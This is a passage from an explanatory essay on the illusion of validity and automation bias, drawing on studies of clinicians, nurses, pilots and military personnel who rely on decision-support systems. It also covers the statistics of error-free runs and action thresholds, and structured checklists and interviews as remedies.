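*Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic* (Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski, 1981) documents this kind of filtering in an outpatient clinic, where the filter was the doctors' own judgment and not software. The doctors relied on chest radiographs to diagnose pneumonia but did not order them for every patient who had it, so they learned what pneumonia looked like from an incomplete set of cases. They preferred to use the signs associated with pneumonia in the cases their own orders had revealed, even though the signs associated with all the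 pneumonia cases predicted the disease more accurately. Both findings were statistically significant (*p* < 0.001).

For example, suppose 100 patients have pneumonia and half of them have a fever. Doctors consider fever typical of pneumonia, so they order radiographs for 90% of the patients with fever and 30% of the others. If the radiographs detect every case they cover, they confirm pneumonia in 45 patients with fever and 15 without. Fever is then present in 75% of confirmed cases, although it is present in only half of all cases. The difference results from how the doctors ordered radiographs, but it appears to support their belief about fever and will encourage them to order radiographs the same way next year.

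The doctors apparently reasoned well about probabilities, but this could not make up for the cases missing from their sample. In Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009), *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, physicians overestimated the probability that patients had pneumonia. But they were sensitive to how much each symptom's presence or absence changed that probability, and they appeared to use base rates correctly, unlike the students who judged Tom W.

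Each doctor may also see a different sample of cases. In Christensen-Szalanski's *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, most physicians seemed to treat a patient as having pneumonia once the probability passed some threshold, but the threshold varied widely between them. A doctor who orders radiographs freely will find more unusual cases than a colleague who orders few, and the colleague will have less reason to think such cases exist.

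Diagnoses are still not always checked. In northern Israel, according to *Community-acquired pneumonia* (2022), fewer than half of the patients whose family doctor diagnosed pneumonia had a chest X-ray. The doctors referred 60% of these patients, and 78% of those referred went. Access to a radiology facility was a major factor. Some patients faced a drive of up to an hour after seeing the doctor, so the outcome of a case can go unrecorded because of where they live.

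Even a completed test may not settle whether a diagnosis was right. *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* (2024) quotes a clinician who would probably have treated a patient for pneumonia even if her X-ray had been negative. That is defensible, since a negative X-ray does not always rule out pneumonia. But a clinician who counts a positive result as confirmation and a negative one as inconclusive will rarely find that a diagnosis was wrong.

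### What complete feedback can teach

Missing outcomes sometimes do little lasting harm to learning. In *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012) compared people who learned the outcome of every case with people who learned it only when they decided "yes", as employers see only how the people they hire turn out. Base rates were 20%, 50% or 80%. People with complete feedback did best, but their advantage was small after 300 practice cases.

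At the two higher base rates, people who saw outcomes only after a "yes" also said "yes" less often than those who saw every outcome. A likely reason is that they saw the bad cases they had accepted but not the good cases they had rejected, which gave them more reason to become stricter than to relax. In the loan office, this would mean turning away more and more people who would have repaid.

Most jobs also provide less feedback than three hundred cases with prompt answers. Fischhoff and Slovic (1978) point out in *A Little Learning* that everyday cases are usually far apart, and that the results are often ambiguous or arrive after people have forgotten what they predicted and why. To give people better conditions, they had some participants study a small set of examples with the correct answers, while others studied the same examples without answers. Both groups then judged new cases and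 estimated the probability that each judgment was right.

In one experiment, participants judged whether an American or a European had written a short Latin sentence. In another, they classified ulcers as malignant or benign based on seven signs. Other tasks included predicting whether a stock would rise or fall, based on a chart of its past prices and trading volume.

| Task | Answers shown: correct | Answers shown: average confidence | No answers: correct | No answers: average confidence |
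|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 77.0% | 74.5% | 53.3% | 64.5% |
| Ulcers | 76.3% | 70.2% | 58.5% | 59.9% |
| Stocks | 49.3% | 64.3% | 44.0% | 67.1% |
| Horse races | 41.5% | 60.3% | 39.1% | 65.1% |
| Children's drawings | 54.1% | 66.7% | 52.3% | 67.7% |

Fischhoff and Slovic intended all these tasks to be impossible, and expected that seeing the answers would make people overconfident. But people learned to recognize the handwriting from ten examples and the ulcers from eight, and their confidence in these tasks was slightly below their accuracy. In the other three tasks they learned little or nothing, and their confidence was 13 to 19 points too high. People who never saw the answers were also overconfident, so the answers did not cause the overconfidence, but they did not eliminate it either.

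Fischhoff and Slovic concluded that even slight familiarity with a task gives people many ideas about how to do it, and that they assume these ideas are correct without properly testing them. Telling participants that one of the tasks was nearly impossible reduced their overconfidence only modestly.

Even long experience may not be enough to correct people who start with the wrong idea of a problem. In Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2020), *Mental Models and Learning*, most participants initially neglected the base rate in a simple probability problem. They learned slowly and only partially over 200 rounds of feedback.

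Overconfidence in their own judgment can also keep people from learning how much a good system could help them. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, asked people to judge from five cues whether a prospective juror favored physician-assisted suicide. Participants could consult an equation that classified 77% of the jurors correctly. In all three experiments, they seldom consulted it, were less accurate than it was, and were highly overconfident.

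### How little an error-free run proves

Users often trust a system because they have never seen it make a mistake. How much this is worth depends on the number of cases. If a system errs in a proportion *p* of cases, and the errors are independent, the chance that it gets *n* cases in a row right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean run of that length would happen only 5% of the time:

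(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small error rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

| Cases in a row without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A user needs about 300 cases without an error to support the claim that a system is 99% accurate. Twenty such cases are compatible with an error rate as high as 14%. A system that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right, and one that is right 99% of the time has an 82% chance, so the run favors the better system by only a little over two to one. The run helps rule out a poor system, because one that is right 80% of the time would get 20 in a row right only about 1% of the time. But over 1,000 cases, a system that is 95% accurate would make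 about 50 errors, while one that is 99% accurate would make about 10.

These figures hold only if the user would have noticed every error. If she notices only half of them, the upper bound on the error rate roughly doubles, and 300 apparently clean cases support 98% accuracy instead of 99%. If nobody checks the recommendations, a clean record of any length is no evidence of accuracy. The cases must also be independent, because a hospital learns much less from 300 alerts about ten patients than from 300 alerts about 300 patients.

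An average can also hide a weakness in one type of case. If a type makes up 2% of cases, 300 cases will include about six of it. Even if the system gets all six right, the upper bound on its error rate for that type is still 39%. A user could therefore have good reason to trust the system in general but almost none to trust it with an unusual patient.

People who repeatedly make the same kind of decision and learn from the results tend to give rare outcomes too little weight, as Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022) discuss in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*. One explanation is that people rely on a small sample of past outcomes, which often contains no rare events. Studies of individual decisions point instead to a strong short-sighted tendency in a minority of people. Under either explanation, a user who has seen only successes is likely to act as though failures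 do not happen.

### Can a user develop a reliable feel for a system?

Some people do learn from experience when to trust their intuition. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for intuitive expertise* sets two demanding conditions for this. The environment must be predictable, so that the cues a person can observe have a stable relationship with what happens later. The person must also have a chance to learn those regularities, through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can learn to recognize infections before blood tests detect them, because the early signs exist and the nurses soon find out which infants became ill. A stock picker has no such signs to learn, because any public information that could predict a share's price would already have affected it.

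Fischhoff and Slovic's experiments fit these conditions well. The ulcer cases were artificial, and in each one the signs known to be valid pointed overwhelmingly to one diagnosis, so the environment was regular and people could learn from the answers. The stock charts had no such regularity.

A person working with a decision support system has to learn both the subject and how reliable the system is. A nurse may be excellent at recognizing sepsis and still not know when a sepsis alert is likely to be wrong. Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness *fractionated expertise*, and give the example of auditors who are skilled with accounts receivable but much less skilled at detecting fraud. They think it contributes to the illusion of validity, because professionals have trouble seeing where their skill ends.

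How well users can learn a system's reliability depends partly on whether they get clear feedback about its errors. Someone who dictates notes to transcription software can check each sentence against what she just said. If the software regularly fails on drug names, she will soon know to check them. A recruiter using a hiring tool learns about the people he hires months later, when training and management have already affected their work, and learns nothing about the applicants he didn't hire. If a doctor treats a patient after a sepsis alert and the patient stays well, the doctor can't tell from that outcome whether the treatment worked or the alert was false.

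Loans are a particularly hard case. Kahneman and Klein class predicting defaults as a low-validity task because defaults are rare, and they recommend that algorithms replace loan officers for this task. They also want people to keep monitoring any algorithm's performance and watch for changes in its environment, but they acknowledge that operators become less vigilant once an algorithm makes the decisions. An officer who cannot predict defaults well is unlikely to sense when a tool has become worse at predicting them. The monitoring would have to rely on recorded outcomes, and a log or training that shows users the system's record could supply some of the feedback missing from daily work.

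Even when a user has learned from experience when to trust a system, a software update can make that knowledge unreliable. For example, a radiologist might learn that her software is wrong in 5 of every 100 cases, all of them scans with a certain kind of blur. She checks those scans herself and catches all five errors. An update then reduces the errors to 3 in every 100 cases, but these are clear scans of small lesions. She keeps checking the blurred scans and trusting the clear ones, so she now misses three errors in every 100 cases, where before she missed none.

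The first of Kahneman and Klein's conditions has failed here, because the relationship between the cue (blur) and the outcome (an error) did not last. A new scanner or a different mix of patients could also break it, without any software update. The count of correct cases starts again with the new version, because 300 correct answers from the old version put an upper limit on the likely error rate of that version only. If the hospital has kept the old scans and confirmed diagnoses, including those of patients whom the software had cleared, it can run the new version on them and count the errors before anyone relies on it, instead of waiting for 300 new patients.

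## Is the illusion more dangerous when the stakes are high?

A missed lesion on a routine scan and a missile fired at a friendly aircraft can both result from trusting a recommendation more than its record justifies. High stakes could make each such error more harmful, and could also make people err more often. Arithmetic is enough to work out the added harm, but only experiments can show whether people follow bad recommendations more often when more depends on them.

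### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose a system displays the probability *p* that a patient needs an operation. Operating on a patient who doesn't need it costs *A*, failing to operate on one who does costs *B*, and a correct decision costs nothing. The expected loss is (1 − *p*)*A* from operating and *pB* from holding back. Operating is therefore the better choice when (1 − *p*)*A* is less than *pB*, which rearranges to

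*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*)

The fraction on the right is the action threshold. If a needless operation is 99 times as bad as missing a needed one (*A* = 99, *B* = 1), the surgeon should operate only when the probability is above 0.99.

Now suppose the system displays 99.5% but is right in only 95% of the cases where it does so. A surgeon who believes the display calculates an expected loss of 0.495 from operating and 0.995 from holding back, so she operates. The true expected losses are 4.95 and 0.95, so operating has about five times the expected loss of holding back.

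The same overconfidence has different effects when the costs are different:

| Cost of wrongful action | Cost of wrongful inaction | Action threshold | True expected loss from acting | True expected loss from holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 99% | 4.95 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 2.50 | 47.50 |
| 1 | 99 | 1% | 0.05 | 94.05 |

A display of 99.5% makes acting look right in every row, and acting is actually wrong only in the row where wrongful action costs 99. With equal costs, both 99.5% and 95% are far above the threshold, so the overconfidence changes nothing. Multiplying all the costs by a million would not move any of the thresholds. Large costs make a wrong decision more harmful, but lopsided costs also matter because they allow a smaller error in confidence to cause one.

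When failing to act is the more harmful mistake, as with sepsis, an overconfident all-clear is dangerous, while an overconfident alarm does little harm. If the system displays a 0.5% risk when the true risk is 5%, a nurse who trusts it will withhold treatment, with an expected loss of 4.95 compared with 0.95 for treating.

Extreme thresholds are also hard to verify. Under the earlier rule, *n* cases without an error put an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the error rate, so a user needs about 3(*A* + *B*)/*B* error-free cases at a given score before relying on it. That is 300 cases when wrongful action is 99 times as harmful as wrongful inaction, and 3,000 when it is 999 times as harmful. A system for rare emergencies may never produce that many.

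### Skipping the check

Overconfidence can do harm even when both kinds of error are equally bad, because most users can check before they decide, and overconfidence can lead them to skip worthwhile checks. Suppose a check always reveals the truth and either error brings a loss of 50. A displayed confidence of 99.5% makes the expected loss from acting look like 0.25, so a user would refuse any check whose burden in time and trouble is greater than that. The true expected loss is 2.50, so the user would skip every worthwhile check with a burden between 0.25 and 2.50.

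The illusion of validity matters most when an action cannot be undone. A bank that freezes an account by mistake can check afterwards and unfreeze it, so the mistake causes only some inconvenience. A surgeon who amputates a leg by mistake cannot restore it. Irreversible mistakes therefore do more harm, and a check can only help if it comes before the action.

### When the model may be flawed

A display of 99.5% takes for granted that the model behind it works. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) examined this assumption in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper on estimates of very unlikely disasters that uses the safety calculations for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as its test case. They pointed out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the condition that the argument is sound. The full probability of a disaster X is

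P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a model's estimate of a risk is one in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1%. The possibility of a flaw adds 0.01 × 0.001, or ten in a million, for a total of about eleven in a million. A better calculation that lowered the model's estimate to one in a billion would reduce the total only to about ten in a million.

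The chance of a flaw and the risk given a flaw are both guesses, and different guesses give different answers. If the risk given a flaw is still one in a million, the total doesn't change. But anyone who relies on the one-in-a-million figure is also guessing that flaws are extremely rare or harmless. The correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities, since a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw can barely change an estimate of 60%. It matters for probabilities close to 0 or 100%, which is also where the threshold for acting lies when one kind of error is much worse than the other.

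Emergencies also make flaws more likely, because they tend to differ from the conditions in which developers trained and tested the system. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a review of military decision support, notes that models which had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in aerial images of Houston might not work in Germany or Russia. Operators can't always see that performance has dropped.

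Probasco and colleagues also warn against expecting certainty about an opponent's next move. After enough coin tosses, someone can be almost sure that a coin is fair and still be unable to predict the next toss. A commander with a detailed map of enemy positions may likewise feel that he knows what the enemy will do, even though the map only improves his knowledge of where the enemy is now.

### Nurses and misleading predictions

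People might examine advice more carefully when a life depends on it. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes an experiment in which Morey, Rayo and Woods tested how well nurses cope with bad predictions. The 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. They did well if they showed more concern for the patients who were heading for an emergency than for the others. They worked without AI, with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, with AI annotations on the patient's data, or with both the prediction and the annotations.

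Participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Performance was measured by how well participants' concern distinguished emergencies from non-emergencies. A fall of 100% means that their concern no longer distinguished the two at all, and a larger fall means that they were more concerned about patients who were not having emergencies.

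The misleading predictions did this damage in cases that nurses handled easily without AI. Vital signs and lab results were on the screen throughout, but Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that annotations that did not support a wrong prediction had very little influence compared with the prediction itself. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which, according to Rayo, "swept everything else away". Morey and colleagues think the participants could not reliably tell when the AI was wrong, not that they were lazy or had knowingly handed over the decision.

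The losses were larger than the gains, but that alone doesn't make the system harmful on average. At the midpoints, a 60% gain and a 108% loss, the most misleading predictions would have to make up about 36% of cases to cancel the benefit of the best ones. A hospital's average results could clearly improve while it still lost patients whom its nurses would have saved unaided. When an error does much more harm than a correct decision does good, a few such losses can outweigh many small gains.

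A medical setting and some clinical training did not protect participants in the experiment from errors. However, the experiment does not show that high stakes cause errors, because every participant worked on the same kind of case, no patient was at risk, and most participants were undergraduates.

### Do higher stakes make people more careful?

Some researchers have tested whether stakes change behavior by varying what the decision-maker personally stands to gain or lose. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, money and feedback made people reject wrong advice more often. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), people who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation bias errors.

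This remedy worked less well on professionals. In an earlier simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that imposing accountability on airline pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may simply be more careful people. Some pilots also falsely remembered seeing cues that would have supported the machine's warning. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, adds that pilots trusted systems such as engine-fire detectors too much even when they knew the systems could fail.

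Other experiments vary the harm to third parties. For *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a decision support system for military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel (abstract in Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. This gap was largest when the expected collateral damage was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information (Shereshevsky, 2026, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*). The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

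This result is the most direct evidence against the idea that high stakes make people defer to machines. It fits what Shereshevsky describes as a wider tendency in high-risk settings toward algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice in favor of less accurate judgment. He also criticizes legal scholars for assuming, with little evidence, that people will approve a machine's targets without scrutiny. But he cautions that the result comes from a single study with clear limitations.

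People's reluctance to follow a machine doesn't show that they judge its recommendations accurately. More collateral damage makes a wrongful strike more harmful, so people should demand stronger evidence before acting, whether it comes from an officer or a machine. They should demand more from the machine than from the officer only if the machine is less accurate. The extra detail made people more willing to follow the machine, which was right if it helped them recognize sound recommendations. But if it made every recommendation look more coherent, it may have replaced some of their aversion with the illusion of validity.

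### Cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports another experiment, which compared people who are preparing for military decisions with people who are not. The first group was 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, surveyed in 2025. The second was 702 people aged 25 or younger from a 2022 survey in nine countries, all of whom had attended university.

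Participants had up to ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or the enemy's. An AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers analyzed automation bias only in the easier trials, where participants could verify the right answer from the image. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for practice scores, AI background and other differences.

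The cadets also paid more attention than the public to the adviser's credentials. They changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still undergoing tests. The public switched about equally often (11.7% and 11.4%). The researchers randomized whether the advice was right, so the description was as uninformative as Fregosi and colleagues' confidence labels. The cadets had no way of knowing that, and in real life it is sensible to trust a well-tested system more.

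Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials, and conclude that people discount correct advice more readily than they accept incorrect advice. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers counted people as following the advice only if they switched to it. The 516 cadet trials in this analysis roughly equal the total number of easy trials with AI advice (236 × 5 × 44% ≈ 519). The analysis therefore seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and kept it, which does not show aversion to the advice.

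The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. West Point teaches its students about AI and decisions in war, and Kahn and colleagues think this training probably helped. The cadets had also volunteered for the survey, took it three years after the public did, and scored 77% in the practice round, compared with the public's 52%. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five trials give only a rough measure of skill. No one's life depended on the answers, so the experiment compares two groups of people but doesn't test the effect of higher stakes.

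### Difficulty, speed and reliability

The evidence does not show that high stakes by themselves make people trust machines more, and *Black Box Warfare* suggests the opposite. But high-stakes decisions are often difficult and urgent, and difficulty and urgency have their own effects.

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three experiments on difficulty with 1,500 people. Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, received advice, and estimated again. They were told the advice came either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 people. The researchers measured the *weight on advice*, which is how far a person moves toward the advice divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses 100, hears 200 and changes to 140 has given the advice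 a weight of 0.4.

In the first experiment, labeling advice as coming from an algorithm raised the weight people gave to it by about 0.11 for easy photographs and by a further 0.04 for hard ones. The extra reliance on the algorithm for hard photographs was almost the same in all three experiments. This effect is statistically reliable but small. Bogert and colleagues note that earlier experiments found either no effect of difficulty or the opposite effect. It is also reasonable to rely more on advice when a task is hard. In the third experiment, where half of the advice was 100% too high, people gave bad advice less weight, and they reduced the weight more when it came from the algorithm than when it came from the crowd. Counting people in a photograph puts no one in danger, so these results concern only difficulty.

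When a system generates targets faster, reviewers have less time to find contrary evidence for each one. Shereshevsky imagines a traditional process that identifies one hundred targets a year and an AI system that generates fifty a day. A single reviewer working eight hours a day would have under ten minutes for each AI-generated target, compared with two or three working days for each target from the traditional process. More reviewers could restore the time, but armies often adopt these systems so that they need fewer staff. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in a US Army corps, using targeting software called the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war.

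Individual care may not help if an organization has already decided how much certainty it requires. Kahn and colleagues think that Israeli operators' use of Lavender, a system that searches for suspected combatants, reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had accepted. They consider early reports that operators had only seconds to approve each target probably incorrect. If commanders did set the threshold for action, an operator who followed the rules perfectly would have repeated any mistake in it.

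A high action threshold calls for a very accurate system, but people watch accurate systems less closely. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People may therefore be least ready to catch errors in the systems most suitable for high-stakes decisions.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

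Several of these conditions were present when US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in the Iraq war. On 22 March 2003, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The operators had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men on board. Coco notes that the operators could have overridden the classification, and that writers often cite the case as an example of automation bias.

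The UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004) gives a more complicated account. The criteria for recognizing an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover the many types worldwide, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but their training had not focused on recognizing false alarms.

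This resembles the illusion of validity at least as much as automation bias. The object was flying like a missile and gave no friendly signal, so the crew's evidence matched the machine's output. Such a match was easy to get because the criteria were so broad that many harmless objects could have met them.

The consequences of firing wrongly and of wrongly holding fire were also less unequal than they look in hindsight. If the object had been a missile, holding fire could have killed the crew. Because either mistake could do grave harm, a moderate probability of a missile would have justified firing, and the main error was overestimating that probability. Investigators concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the crew did not know that.

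On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, found in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that the system's operating procedures were largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, which was not the situation in Iraq. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq had launched nine ballistic missiles at defended areas.

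These numbers make the base rate very low. Suppose a system detects all nine missiles and mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It will report about four false missiles along with the nine real ones, so almost a third of the missiles it reports will be friendly aircraft. An operator who knows only that the system classifies 99.99% of friendly flights correctly would probably not expect so many false reports.

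Rejecting a correct system can also be deadly. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The Navy's investigation used the term "scenario fulfillment" for how crew members had unconsciously made the data fit an attack they expected. In this case, the coherent but false story came from the crew. In 1983, by contrast, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly disbelieved an early-warning system that reported incoming American missiles. Such cases show that both deference and distrust can be disastrous, but they cannot show how often either happens, because people remember them for their outcomes.

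### One error at many sites

When many hospitals or batteries use the same system, they share its flaws. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a different system, and each system independently has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. On average one hospital has a flawed system, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in a million. If all 100 use the same system, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that every hospital has a flawed system.

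The expected number of affected hospitals is the same, so the shared system is worse only if simultaneous failures do more damage than separate ones. They often do, because one hospital in trouble can send patients to its neighbors, but not if they are all making the same mistake. Repetition also adds to the danger, as the Patriot case shows. The Defense Science Board pointed out that some 60 Patriot units watching 41,000 sorties could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to kill someone.

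Errors can also be harder to notice when hospitals share a system. A doctor who is unsure about a recommendation might ask a colleague at another hospital, whose system gives the same answer. If both hospitals run the same software on the same test results, the agreement adds no evidence that the recommendation is right.

Sharing the software also lets the hospitals pool their records. If each of the 100 hospitals confirms the outcomes of 30 cases, together they have 3,000, enough to detect an error rate that no single hospital could measure. One correction can then fix the software at every hospital.

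## How is a checklist supposed to break the illusion, and does it?

A hospital that cannot make its alert software more accurate can still change what a nurse does between reading an alert and acting on it. For example, it can adopt a *rule-book protocol*, a set of steps written before the case arrives that the user must complete before acting on a recommendation. A *checklist* is a protocol that lists items for the user to confirm one by one.

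Written steps can prompt a nurse who has just read a sepsis alert to check evidence she would have skipped, such as how much urine the patient is passing. They can also set the order, so that she examines the patient before she reads the software's explanation, and require her to judge every finding separately before reaching an overall verdict.

How well a checklist works depends heavily on which evidence its steps cover. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, argues that many if not most errors of judgment in electronic cockpits are failures to notice information that is inconsistent with the rest. Her example is an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg. The pilots apparently wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees and set "−33", but the autopilot was in a different mode, in which that setting meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft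 hit a mountain several miles short of the airport. A checklist step that had the pilots compare the mode with the rate of descent would have exposed the mistake, whereas one that only had them confirm the number would not.

Mosier's advice that pilots seek coherence is compatible with Kahneman and Tversky's warning against trusting it. Cockpit instruments are so reliable that agreement among all the relevant ones is good evidence, but the Strasbourg crew's interpretation was coherent only because it left one of them out. Evidence in a hospital is much less reliable, so even complete agreement can mislead.

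### Why "be careful" is not enough

A general instruction to check the machine leaves the user to decide what to check and when to stop. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that compared such instructions. In it, 144 students worked alone or in pairs on a simplified flight task, with an automated monitor that announced events and recommended responses. Six of the recommendations contradicted the gauges or the map, which the students knew were always accurate.

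| Training | Wrong recommendations followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can verify the monitor's recommendations | 3.84 |
| You must verify them | 3.31 |
| You must verify them, and here are the errors people tend to make | 2.59 |

Only the last kind of training made a statistically reliable difference. Showing half of the students the word "Verify" beside every recommendation had no effect, and neither did adding a second crew member. The second result is a concern for hospitals that rely on a second signature.

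Teaching students about the specific errors cut the number of wrong recommendations they followed by about a third. But those students still followed 43% of the wrong recommendations, and the training did not reduce errors on events that the monitor failed to announce. In another experiment in the same report, students thought the monitor's recommendations were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed an average of 3.92 out of six wrong recommendations.

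The instruction "You must verify" lacks most of what could make a written step work. The students did not have to record what the gauge showed, so they could skip the check or glance at the gauge without taking in the reading. They were also steering with a joystick the whole time.

### The army interview

Kahneman's own remedy was more specific. According to *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, he read a book by the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1955, while he was assessing soldiers. Meehl had reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the experts had.

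The army then asked Kahneman to redesign its interview for combat recruits, as he recounts in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Interviewers had been talking to each recruit for 15 to 20 minutes and forming a general impression, which turned out to predict almost nothing. The new interview went as follows:

1. The interviewer covered six traits in a fixed order, including responsibility and sociability.
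2. For each trait, he asked prepared factual questions about the recruit's past, such as how many jobs he had held and how often he saw his friends.
3. He scored that trait from 1 to 5 before moving on to the next.
4. After the sixth score, he closed his eyes, imagined the recruit as a soldier, and gave an overall score from 1 to 5.

The last step, the closed-eyes score, was a concession to the interviewers, who disliked giving up their intuition. One complained that Kahneman was turning them into robots. When commanders' evaluations came in some months later, the sum of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old impressions had, though still far from perfectly. To Kahneman's surprise, the closed-eyes score did as well as the sum, even though the same interviewers' intuition had been nearly worthless when it came at the start.

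This evidence is a recollection, and it compares an old method with a new one without random assignment. The new interview also changed several things at once, so the improvement may have come as much from the factual questions as from the separate scores.

There is a good statistical reason to keep the scores separate, though. The earlier formula for two cues extends to any number *k* of equally good ratings, each with validity *r* and each correlated *c* with the others:

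R² = *kr*² / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

Suppose each of six ratings has a validity of 0.2. If a strong first impression influences them all, so that they correlate at 0.8, their sum has a validity of 0.22, and the last five ratings have added almost nothing. If the interviewer judges each trait on its own evidence and the correlation drops to 0.2, the validity of the sum is 0.35. The calculation assumes that the ratings are equally valid in both cases. The six matching scores would feel more convincing to the interviewer, for the same reason that the correlated aptitude tests did.

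Fixed steps also make people more consistent. *Conditions for intuitive expertise* describes a study by Goldberg (1970), in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a statistical model of each clinician's judgments, and the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. The models did better because they treated the same evidence the same way every time, not because they had more information.

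Research on hiring gives firmer support. Sackett and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, put the average validity of structured interviews at .42 and of unstructured ones at .19. "Structured" covers many practices, including asking everyone the same questions, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to delaying the overall verdict. A validity of .42 also leaves most of the variation in job performance unexplained, so certainty is unwarranted even after a structured interview.

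### The Mediating Assessments Protocol

Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony adapted the interview for large one-off decisions in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019) and called the result the *Mediating Assessments Protocol*. The mediating assessments are separate judgments that come between the raw evidence and the final decision, like the six trait scores in the interview.

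Take a bank committee that must decide on a large loan to a shipping company, which the bank's software recommends approving.

1. Before discussing the loan, the committee lists the few questions on which it depends, say the company's cash flow, its managers, the value of its ships and the outlook for freight prices.
2. Analysts answer each question from the facts and score it, ideally without knowing how their colleagues have scored the others.
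3. The committee goes through the scores one at a time. If someone starts arguing for or against the loan, the chair stops the discussion.
4. When every score is settled, the committee looks at all of them together and decides.

In the last step, the members may use their intuition and need not follow the average score. If the ships turn out to be worthless as security, that may be enough to refuse the loan, however good the other scores are. Separate scores also make conflicts visible, so a committee that sees strong cash flow beside a poor outlook for freight has to discuss the conflict, which a single fluent report could have obscured.

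There is little direct evidence for the protocol. Its support comes mostly by analogy from job interviews, where an employer makes many similar decisions and can compare them with later performance. A trial on big acquisitions would be very hard to run, because a company may make only a few in a decade and it takes years to learn how they went. The analogy seems reasonable to methodologists because halo effects are not limited to judgments of job candidates.

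It also depends on the assessments being independent. If the bank's software writes all four, one mistaken assumption about the company can appear in every score, and the committee would then review the same error four times.

### What happened in operating rooms

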